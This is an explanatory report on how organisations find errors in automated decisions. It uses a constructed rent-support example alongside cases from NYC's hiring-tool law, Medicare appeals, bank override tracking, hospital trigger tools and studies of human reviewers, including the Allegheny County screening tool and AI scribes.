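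The inspector general's 2019 sample, which also covered 250 refusals to pay bills, included a software error much like the one in the rent-support example. An insurer's program should have sent bills from providers with several tax numbers to staff, who would choose the right one. Instead, it chose a wrong number for a physical therapy provider, treated the provider as outside the insurer's network and refused to pay $108. The insurer discovered the fault after the inspectors requested its data, and told them that 163 other bills might have the same problem. In another case, the insurer corrected its system after a provider disputed a refusal and sent a screenshot as proof, which shows that one complaint can be enough to get a fault fixed if somebody looks for its cause.

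### Two complaints about hiring tools in two years

New York City relies mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the first two years of enforcement in a report published in December 2025.

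The department received only two complaints in that time, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 helpline to see how complaints were handled. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer who had allegedly broken the law.

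Lost calls probably explain only a small part of why so few complaints arrived. If three-quarters of real complaints were also lost, the two that arrived would imply about eight attempts in a city of more than eight million people. A more basic obstacle is that candidates often cannot detect a violation. Someone who receives no notice may not know that the employer used a tool, and so may not realize that the missing notice was a violation.

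The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies without waiting for complaints and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence and the data used. These were not confirmed violations, and one company may account for several of them. Because all 32 companies had published something, the staff could not tell from this review how many employers used a tool and published nothing.

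The department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, and replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But it had barely looked beyond complaints, and its helpline was losing most of the test calls, so the lack of evidence is a poor reason to believe that violations were not widespread.

### Estimating silence from duplicate reports

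Cities that rely on residents to report fallen branches and other hazards face a similar problem. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few hazards, or its residents may not report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeated reports of the same incident to separate these explanations.

The city does not know when a branch fell, so it cannot measure how long the first report took to arrive. But once somebody has reported the branch, the city knows that it is there and can count how many more people report it before a crew removes it. The reporting rate, λ, is then roughly

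λ = further reports / total days between first report and removal.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported branches, and the city removes each branch ten days after the first report. Over the 1,000 branch-days in each neighbourhood, residents of the first send 200 further reports and residents of the second send 50, so the reporting rate λ is 0.2 per branch per day in the first and 0.05 in the second. If people report independently and at a steady rate, the average wait for a first report is 1/λ, or 5 days in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second.

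The calculation leaves out each branch's first report because every branch on the list has one. Including them would give rates of 0.3 and 0.15, making a fourfold difference look twofold.

The city can also use the rate λ to estimate how many incidents it never hears about. If unreported branches disappear after 30 days, the share that nobody reports is e^(−30λ), which is about 0.2% in the first neighbourhood and 22% in the second. The second neighbourhood therefore had about 129 fallen branches, of which 100 were reported.

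New York's parks department gave the researchers anonymous caller identifiers so that they could remove repeat reports by the same person, which could make a whole street seem more likely to report problems than it was. They found that reporting rates were substantially higher for more hazardous incidents. Rates also tended to be higher in New York neighbourhoods with higher population density, more college graduates, higher median incomes and a larger white population. These correlations don't show which of these characteristics, if any, makes people report more.

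The method works because many people can see the same branch and report it independently. Usually only one person is in a position to complain about an individual decision, so there are no independent duplicates to count. If a refused applicant and her adviser both write, the first letter probably prompted the second. The method works better for failures that affect many people, such as an application website that crashes or an office that sends everyone the wrong form.

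The agency could also treat the faulty update as one incident that many people can report. With a reporting rate of 2%, about one justified complaint arrives each month, so the first would take about a month on average. The agency can use this to estimate how soon it might hear of a fault of this size, but not how many of those affected stayed silent. To count them, it has to identify all 48 by other means and then check how many complained.

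### Complaints that software helps to write

Reporting rates also change over time. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, so the same number of denials would now produce about 50% more appeals even if insurers' decisions had not changed.

AI writing tools could cause much larger changes, because they remove much of the work of complaining. The CFPB already attributes part of the rise in its complaints to their use. The effect on monitoring depends on who uses them. The table starts from the rent-support example, with 2% of those wrongly refused reporting it.

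| Constructed change | All complaints per month | Share from applicants paid fortnightly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 61 | 3.5% |
| Correctly refused people complain twice as often | 121 | 2.8% |
| Everyone complains twice as often | 122 | 3.5% |
| Only the wrongly refused complain more, at 10% | 65 | 9.3% |

In the second and third cases, complaints double although the software makes the same number of errors as before. In the last case, they rise by only four a month, but the error becomes much easier to find. A manager who looked only at the total would worry about the wrong months. The number of complaints that staff uphold is a better measure, since it stays at about one a month in the second case, but staff have to check 121 complaints to find that one.

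AI could help people who struggle to write a formal complaint, but it could also make the raw number of complaints less useful. Removing exact duplicates helps, but rejecting complaints because they sound machine-written would also exclude people with real grievances who needed help expressing them.

### Reaching people who have not complained

The simplest remedy is a better refusal letter. "We counted your income as 800 a week, based on a wage of 800 paid weekly" gives the applicant two facts she can check against her payslip. Such a letter might also reduce complaints from people who can see that the agency's figures are right. The letter has to state the values the system used, because a general statement that software assisted with the decision would not help the applicant find this error.

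For Local Law 144, the Comptroller recommended clearer instructions for filing complaints, better routing of calls and outreach to reduce barriers to reporting. These measures address obstacles that the test calls exposed, but it is too early to know how many more complaints they will bring. Outreach also changes the reporting rate, so the rent-support agency should record where and when it holds any advice sessions. Complaints from a region may rise after a session there even if the error rate has not changed.

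Another approach is to reduce the number of steps a person has to take. In Medicare Advantage, where a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. In Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces, which have no automatic outside review, the figures were 47% and 43%. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of review may encourage insurers to examine first appeals more carefully. But the programmes differ in many other ways, and automatic review does not help the large majority who never file a first appeal.

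Surveys can reach that majority. In a KFF poll in July 2025, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed their access to a treatment, service or medication in the past two years. The poll measures people's experience, not whether the insurer was wrong, so a deployer should also ask for evidence. If everyone replied, the rent-support agency would expect to find about four wrong refusals by asking 100 of the month's 1,248 refused applicants for a payslip, and about seven by asking ten of the 72 who are paid fortnightly. Some will not reply, and they may be the same people who would not complain, which is one reason for the agency to check a random selection of files itself.

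People other than the applicant can also report errors, and they may see patterns that no single applicant could. An advice charity near a factory that pays fortnightly might see the same doubled wage in several clients' letters. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, credit journalists, academics, law firms and civil society groups with some of the most striking discoveries of harm from algorithms. For example, NIST began measuring demographic differences in its regular tests of facial recognition only after outside researchers had published their own audit. It found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

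But outsiders usually have less access than official inspectors. Raji and colleagues surveyed established audit systems in fields such as finance and health, and found that all of them give auditors some way to obtain confidential information, while outside investigators of AI products often struggle to get any. The charity could show the agency several misread payslips, but only the agency could search its log for the other applicants.

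## What is exception review, and which cases should be checked?

To find wrong refusals among people who never complain, the rent-support agency has to reopen their files itself. It cannot reopen all 10,000 a month, so in exception review it selects cases using stated conditions, called triggers. A case that meets a trigger joins a queue, and a trained person reads the whole file.

### Six kinds of trigger

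| Trigger | What puts a case in the queue | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or conflicting data | A field is blank, or two sources differ by more than a set margin | The applicant gives her rent as 600 and the landlord gives it as 750 |
| Low confidence | The model's estimated chance of being right is below a set level | Software that reads scanned payslips is only 60% sure of a figure |
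| Score near a threshold | The score or income lies within a set band around the limit | Weekly income is between 490 and 510, and the limit is 500 |
| Rule breach | A decision breaks a written rule | A payment exceeds the maximum award |
| Override | The final action differs from the system's output | A caseworker approves someone the system would refuse |
| Reversed appeal | An appeal changes the original decision | The agency grants support after seeing a payslip |

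The software can check data, confidence, thresholds and rules before the agency sends its letter, so a reviewer may still prevent a wrong refusal. Overrides and reversed appeals appear only after a person has read the file and disagreed with the system, so errors are probably more common in these cases.

The size of a review queue depends on a chosen setting. If incomes near the limit are evenly spread, widening the band from 10 to 50 on either side gives reviewers five times as many files. A confidence trigger also depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Payslip software that reports 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. If it misreads every payslip from one employer with high confidence, none of them will reach the queue.

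Banks sort applications in a similar way. In *Retail Lending* (2021), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes four results of automated screening: automatic approval, automatic refusal, recommended approval and recommended refusal. Cases with only a recommendation generally go to a member of staff. The OCC adds that many managers prefer to automate as many decisions as they can to reduce costs. The size of a bank's review queue may therefore depend on how many reviewers it will pay for as well as how many cases are doubtful.

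Borderline cases also deserve review because staff have the most discretion over them. In *Fair Lending* (2023), the OCC warns that discrimination may be more likely against applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. A loan officer might suggest ways around a problem to some of these applicants but not others.

### What the reviewer records

Suppose applicant 4412 appeals against her refusal and wins. Her case enters the queue for reversed appeals, and a reviewer completes a short record.

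| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Reversed appeal |
| Evidence checked | Application, payslip, income calculation |
| Correct decision | Approve |
| Original decision | Wrong |
| Cause | Fortnightly wage treated as weekly |
| Could other cases share this cause? | Yes, anyone paid fortnightly since income conversion 7.2 |
| Action | Pay her from June; alert the team responsible for the software |

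As with complaints, the reviewer records the cause separately from why the file was selected for review. The list of causes should include "unknown", or reviewers will pick whichever code seems closest. The question about other cases is the most important one for finding systemic errors.

Reviewers should also record the files in which they found no errors. Ten errors could be 5% of a queue of 200 or half of a queue of 20, which call for different responses. Even then, the error rate describes only the cases in that queue, just as the results of appeals describe only the people who appealed.

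### Overrides in lending

Lenders have tracked overrides for decades, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank regulator, sets out the standard measures in its manual for credit card examiners. The relevant chapter is *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), although the text itself dates from March 2007. A lender gives each applicant a score and sets a cut-off, normally approving people at or above it. A high-side override refuses someone who scored above the cut-off, and a low-side override approves someone who scored below it. The FDIC defines a separate rate for each:

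high-side override rate = refused applicants above the cut-off / all applicants above the cut-off

low-side override rate = approved applicants below the cut-off / all applicants below the cut-off

In a hypothetical example, 600 of a lender's 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off and 400 score below it. Staff refuse 12 of the 600 and approve 40 of the 400. The high-side override rate is 2%, the low-side rate is 10%, and the overall rate is 5.2%. If the lender tracked only the overall rate, it would not notice that staff were five times as likely to override a refusal as an approval.

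The two directions also provide different evidence. The lender can follow the 40 low-side loans and compare them with ordinary ones. If they perform equally well, staff may know something that the scoring model lacks. If many more of them default, staff may be overriding too readily. The lender cannot run the same check on the 12 people refused above the cut-off, because they have no repayment record. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, a guide from the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, suggests that a lender with many high-side overrides consider approving a small portion of these applicants to see how they perform.

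Lenders also record why staff departed from the score. The FDIC distinguishes three common types:

- informational overrides, when management learns something that the score did not include
- policy overrides, when management has set a special rule for some types of application
- intuitional overrides, when staff rely on their own judgement instead of the model

Informational overrides are probably the most useful for finding software faults, because the missing or corrected fact is often something the software should have used. But the reason codes have to be specific. FICO advises against codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous". Forty overrides coded "miscellaneous" look like forty separate judgements, even if staff made thirty of them because the software had misread the same kind of payslip.

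Bank examiners check the number and types of overrides, whether managers read the reports, and how the loans perform. The FDIC also wants them to check whether a lender drops or changes exception codes in ways that distort comparisons of loan performance. If a lender removed the code whenever a borrower's finances improved, the loans that still had it would be mostly the bad ones, and the original decisions would look worse than they were.

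Very high and very low numbers of overrides or exceptions can both be a warning. In *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), another chapter of the manual, the FDIC compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off, though it accepts a temporary rise while staff gain confidence in a new system. It also treats a lack of exceptions as a possible sign that a lender's policy is too general to set clear limits. At the rent-support agency, a month without overrides could mean that the system made no mistakes, or that caseworkers had stopped looking for them.

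The FDIC uses "policy and underwriting exceptions" to mean conditions in *approved* loans that go against the lender's rules. This makes sense for a regulator concerned with bad loans, but it excludes people whom the bank wrongly refuses, a gap the agency should not copy.

### The guidance in force in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the model management guidance that US banks had used since 2011. The replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), covers model monitoring in general terms and does not mention overrides. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

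The guidance also defines a model narrowly. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, and it leaves generative AI and AI agents for later. A program that converts fortnightly wages into weekly ones, for example, would not count as a model. If a bank used the converted wages in a credit-scoring model, the guidance would apply to the conversion only indirectly, through its advice to assess the quality of a model's inputs.

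Regulators have withdrawn only some of their older advice on overrides. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the OCC told banks to review reports on how their overrides performed, but it withdrew that guidance in a 2026 bulletin, *Model Risk Management*. It did not withdraw its fair-lending booklet, which has an appendix on overrides. The FDIC listed two documents it was withdrawing in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and its credit card manual was not one of them. FDIC instructions make that manual the examiners' primary reference for credit card banks. The manual, written in 2007 for credit card lending, therefore appears to be the most detailed federal advice now available on tracking overrides.

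### Why the fortnightly wages reach no queue

A trigger can find only the kinds of problem that its author foresaw. For example, the record of applicant 4412 contains her wage, pay frequency and weekly income, so it passes a check for missing data. The system applies a fixed rule and produces no confidence score, so a check for low confidence cannot flag the case. It calculates her income as 800, far above the limit of 500, so the case is not borderline. Refusing someone with that income follows the rules, and the caseworker did not override the refusal.

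A few of the 48 might enter a queue by coincidence. If their real incomes are spread evenly between 250 and 500 a week, the doubled figures are spread evenly between 500 and 1,000, and about one of the 48 would fall within 10 of the limit. That file would reach a reviewer because its false income happened to be close to 500, and the reviewer might still check only whether the income was over the limit.

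Recalculating each weekly income from the logged wage would expose the error, but someone would have had to make that check a review trigger before the update, and anyone who thought of it would probably have tested the conversion itself. The queue for reversed appeals can expose the error even if nobody anticipated its cause, but only if at least one of the 48 appeals and wins.

### How many random files to check

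An agency can run a random check without first guessing what might go wrong. It picks files from its full list of decisions using random numbers, and reviewers judge each one from the original evidence. The sample has to be large enough to have a good chance of including an error.

Suppose a share p of the decisions is wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, the chance of meeting none has to be 5%:

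(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

| Files drawn from | Wrong refusals among them | p | Files needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 48 of 10,000 | 0.48% | 623 |
| All refusals | 48 of 1,248 | 3.85% | 77 |
| Refusals of applicants paid fortnightly | 48 of 72 | 66.7% | 3 |

Checking only refusals reduces the work to about an eighth. Three files would be enough if the agency already suspected fortnightly pay, but then it would hardly need a random check. (The formula allows for drawing the same file twice. Without repeats, the agency needs slightly fewer, about 604 from all decisions or 75 from the refusals.)

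The agency can spread the work over time, because the fault continues until somebody corrects it. If reviewers check 20 refusals a month, they reach 80 files after four months. By then the agency has wrongly refused 192 people. A smaller monthly sample saves staff time, but the agency wrongly refuses more people before it finds the fault.

A single wrong refusal might be an isolated mistake, but two with the same unusual cause would be a much stronger sign of a systemic error. Reviewers would need to check about 122 refusals to have a 95% chance of finding at least two of the 48. They can also search the log for similar cases as soon as they find one error.

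A sample of refusals contains no wrong approvals. If the update had instead treated weekly wages as fortnightly, it would have halved people's recorded incomes, and the errors would be among the approvals. Reviewers could then check refusals for years without finding one of these errors. The agency should therefore also sample some approvals, even though errors that harm applicants are more concentrated among refusals.

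The same equation shows how much a sample with no errors can prove. This time n is known and p is not. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, reviewers who find no errors in 300 random refusals can be 95% confident that the error rate among refusals is below about 1%. There could still be up to 12 wrong refusals a month. With 77 error-free files, the limit is 3.9%, or about 49 wrong refusals a month, so a sample of 77 is only just large enough to rule out a fault the size of this one.

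Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every error she meets, which is often untrue. In this case she has to notice that the wage is fortnightly and recalculate the income. If she recognises only half of the errors, the agency needs to check 155 refusals instead of 77, or 1,247 files drawn from all decisions instead of 623.

Reviewers can also use random checks to test whether the triggers are useful. Suppose they find six errors among 200 refusals in the low-confidence queue, a rate of 3%. If the error rate in a random sample of refusals is 3.85%, the trigger is no better than chance at finding wrong refusals, and the agency could give those reviewers random files instead.

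### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Reviewers can use two incomplete searches to estimate how many errors both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that in one month complaints lead the agency to 12 wrong refusals. Reviewers separately check a random quarter of the 1,248 refusals, or 312 files, and also find 12. Three people are on both lists. The reviewers have therefore found a quarter of the errors known from complaints (3/12). If they have found a quarter of all the errors as well, the total is four times 12, or 48. In general,

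N = n₁ × n₂/m = 12 × 12/3 = 48,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of people on both. The lists contain 21 different people (12 + 12 − 3), so the estimate implies that another 27 wrong refusals remain undiscovered.

With such a small overlap, chance has a large effect. If only two people had been on both lists, the estimate would have been 72, and with four it would have been 36. An overlap of one gives 144, and an overlap of zero gives no answer. These very high results make the simple formula too high on average. Chapman's correction for small samples reduces the problem:

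N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = 13 × 13/4 − 1 ≈ 41.

The standard error of this estimate is about 13. The fault therefore probably affects dozens of people, but the agency would have to search the log to find the exact number.

In this example, the agency could get the same answer without the complaints. Reviewers found 12 errors in a random quarter of the refusals, and multiplying by four gives 48. Comparing the lists is useful when reviewers miss errors. Suppose they recognise only two-thirds of the errors they see, so they find eight, including two of the 12 on the complaints list. Multiplying by four gives 32, which is too low, but capture-recapture still gives 48 (12 × 8/2), because the small overlap shows that the reviewers are missing errors.

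This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an error's chance of being on the other. Drawing files at random makes the selection independent, but the lists can still become dependent if reviewers see the complaint letters in complainants' files. Reviewers might then recognise all three errors in those files but only six of the nine in the others. The estimate would fall to 36 (12 × 9/3), so the agency should hide complaints from reviewers until they have judged the case.

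The opposite mistake makes the estimate too high. If the complaints team has taken away some of its files, reviewers might find ten errors with an overlap of only one, which gives an estimate of 120.

Estimating the total from two lists is riskier still when both depend on people coming forward. Someone confident enough to complain may also be more likely to visit an advice charity, while others do neither. If complaints and the charity each identify 12 wrong refusals, with six people on both lists, the estimated total is only 24. The people the agency most needs to count contacted nobody, so they are missing from both lists.

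### Three ways of finding harm in hospitals

Classen, Resar and colleagues compared three ways of finding harm in the same hospital stays in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011). They studied injuries from medical care rather than AI, but their methods resemble the choices open to the rent-support agency. They randomly sampled 795 patient records from three large US hospitals in October 2004.

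The researchers used each hospital's voluntary reporting system and automated indicators that search the diagnosis codes assigned when a patient leaves. Trained reviewers also read the records for triggers, such as an abnormal test result, an order to stop a medicine or the use of an antidote. When they found a trigger, they investigated whether the patient had been harmed, and a physician had to confirm the result.

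| Method | Harmful events found | Of these, events in the category "death" |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger-based record review | 354 | 4 |
| Automated indicators | 35 | 4 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 393 | 8 |

Trigger-based review found 90% of the known events, while voluntary reports found about 1%. Automated indicators found few events overall but half of those in the most serious category, so trigger-based review could not fully replace the other methods.

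At one hospital, a physician-led team also reviewed all the available information about each sampled patient. Measured against the team's findings, trigger-based review identified 94.9% of the harmed patients, the automated indicators 5.8%, and voluntary reports none. A broader set of automated codes identified 46.6%, but it also wrongly flagged about 10% of the unharmed patients. Adding triggers to an exception queue is likewise likely to catch more harmful cases but wrongly flag more harmless ones.

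The counts add up to exactly 393, so the table lists no event under more than one method. This is odd, since a review that identified almost 95% of harmed patients should also have found many of the events that the indicators found. Perhaps the researchers listed each event under only one method even when more than one found it. Either way, the table cannot support a capture-recapture estimate, which requires the number of events found by both of two methods. In a later study of 9,017 records from eight hospitals, Kennerly, Kudyakov and colleagues matched record numbers to identify such overlaps.

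The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool, partly funded the study, and all of the study's authors had ties to the institute. The researchers counted any unintended physical injury from care that needed further monitoring or treatment, or that led to death, whether or not it was preventable. Many of the 393 events may therefore not have been mistakes.

The high success rate also does not apply directly to exception queues. Classen and colleagues chose the records at random and used triggers only to guide the reading, whereas reviewers working through an exception queue open only the files that a trigger has flagged. The rent-support agency could adopt the hospital design by drawing refusals at random and giving reviewers a list of warning signs, such as a recorded income much higher than expected from the applicant's payslip.

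## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Random checks, exception queues and everyday casework find errors only if the people reading the files recognise them. In the constructed example, a caseworker let the mistaken refusal of applicant 4412 stand, despite having the authority to approve her. Organisations often judge staff review by the override rate, the share of the system's outputs that staff change, but good and bad reviewing can produce the same rate.

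### What an override rate can mean

The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong and on how staff respond. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that staff override, and f the share of correct outputs that they override, then

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

Suppose caseworkers at the rent-support agency check every refusal before the letter goes out. The table shows four constructed months.

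| Month | Refusals by the system | Wrong refusals overridden | Correct refusals overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update, careful staff | 1,200 | None to find | 12 | 1.0% |
| After the update, staff miss every error | 1,248 | 0 of 48 | 12 | 1.0% |
| After the update, staff catch half of the errors | 1,248 | 24 of 48 | 12 | 2.9% |
| Before the update, staff distrust the system | 1,200 | None to find | 36 | 3.0% |

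A manager who saw a rate of 1% could not tell whether the system had made no mistakes or had wrongly refused 48 people. A rate of about 3% could mean that staff were approving 24 people whom a faulty system had wrongly refused, or 36 people whom a sound system had rightly refused.

Pressure on staff can also keep the override rate low. If they have to justify every override in writing, or their managers count overrides against them, they may notice all 48 errors and still leave the refusals in place. The log would look the same as if they had noticed nothing.

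Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The opposite tendency, to disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes, is called algorithm aversion. Telling either of them from sound judgement requires knowing the right answer, which is sometimes disputed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring tool whose provider defines fairness statistically, while discrimination law depends more on context. A reviewer who overrides the tool could be wrong by the provider's definition but right under the law.

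### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave wrong scores to staff who decide whether to investigate a family. Researchers couldn't ethically have done this on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what the staff did.

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help hotline workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Two models use public records to estimate each child's chance of being removed from home and of being reported again. The tool converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool flags the case for "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without one.

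The fault made live database queries return zeros for some inputs. The researchers compared the scores workers saw with scores recalculated later from corrected inputs. Most pairs of scores were equal or close, and some differences had ordinary causes, such as a later change in which adult the records named as the perpetrator. The study covers 11,802 calls and excludes those that the law required the county to investigate, those linked to open investigations and those without a score.

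Workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it was introduced, but where the recalculated score called for mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong.

| What workers saw | What the recalculation showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score should have been higher | Almost 60% |
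| Score of 11 to 15 | Score was right or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory flag | All flagged cases | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | Flag should not have appeared | 57% |

The effect was strongest when the tool underestimated the risk. Among cases that should have had a mandatory flag, workers investigated about as often when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when the flag appeared. They were worse at spotting overestimates, except among the highest scores. They investigated 57% of the cases with a false flag, although the call itself may have justified some of these investigations.

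The recalculated score is only another estimate of risk, so the researchers also checked what happened after an investigation. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had underestimated and 15% of the others. This suggests the workers had good reasons to investigate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that their study is retrospective, so they could not vary the working conditions to find out which ones helped. They suggest it mattered that workers could listen to the call and look up the correct records themselves. These workers had also learned to make the decision before the tool existed, and staff hired later might rely on it more. The tool displayed no inputs or explanations. Displaying them might have exposed the fault, or discouraged workers from opening the original records.

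The workers corrected many individual cases but apparently did not discover the fault that caused the errors. Similarly, a caseworker at the rent-support agency might check a payslip and approve one applicant without ever learning that the system doubles everyone's fortnightly wages.

### Later findings from Allegheny County

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimates what would have happened if the county had investigated every child whom the tool rated as high risk. The county would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. Part of the difference between the two gaps may arise because the county would have investigated more children overall under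 the hypothetical rule.

The same study shows the risk of judging reviewers with imperfect records. Stapleton and colleagues first calculated that the tool alone was more accurate (51.0%) than workers using it (46.5%). The county then told them that their dataset contained errors in the numbers identifying children, and supplied a better one. With the new data and different rules for excluding cases, the workers were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate, and they add that the workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool. In both analyses, workers reduced the racial gap.

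Interviews suggest that some overrides reflected a general distrust of the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes earlier research in which the county's call screeners had little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable, and made a collaborative game of trying to understand it. But distrust alone would not explain why workers overrode wrong scores more often than right ones.

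A decision can match a score without having been influenced by it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. If a caseworker disregards a middling score but happens to make a decision that agrees with it, an override report would count the decision as acceptance of the tool.

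### Experiments with wrong and biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers and to decide how much of a loan to repay, then used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if they chose well.

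About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference but did not remove bias over nationality. The generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

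These professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. People can therefore reject a system's advice very often and still absorb its bias, so a high override rate does not show that human review protects against discrimination. Only a few euros were at stake, but the participants had relevant professional experience. In follow-up interviews, professionals asked for better guidance on when to override AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving them this guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

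*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice had a much larger effect on radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
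|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns do not show how well the radiologists would have done unaided, so some of the difference may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

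Whether reviewers correct an error also depends on how much work it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. A caseworker at the rent-support agency who can accept a refusal with one click, but has to fill in a form to override it, has the same incentive to let a wrong refusal stand.

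Experiments may exaggerate the problem, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no evidence of bias. Allegheny's hotline workers, who had years of practice and access to the original records, fit that pattern.

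### A signature on every note

Hospitals that use AI scribes rely on a clinician to read and sign each note. In Great Britain, the regulator's view that such a scribe is not a medical device depends on this check. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much a signing clinician would have to catch.

The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of real doctors with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. An AI model flagged 13,678 possible errors in the notes and kept the 5,898 it considered important enough. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, or about 265 distinct errors after merging duplicates, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

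Some of the errors could have harmed a patient. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which might lead a doctor to withhold a standard treatment for a heart attack. Other notes described physical examinations during telephone calls. Notes also contained made-up names, sexes and dates, partly because the scribes had no patient records to draw on. Excluding those made-up details lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%.

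The failure rate depended heavily on the standard the checkers applied. The researchers rechecked 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes. In one version, they told the checkers to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, instead of refuting any finding that could defensibly be refuted.

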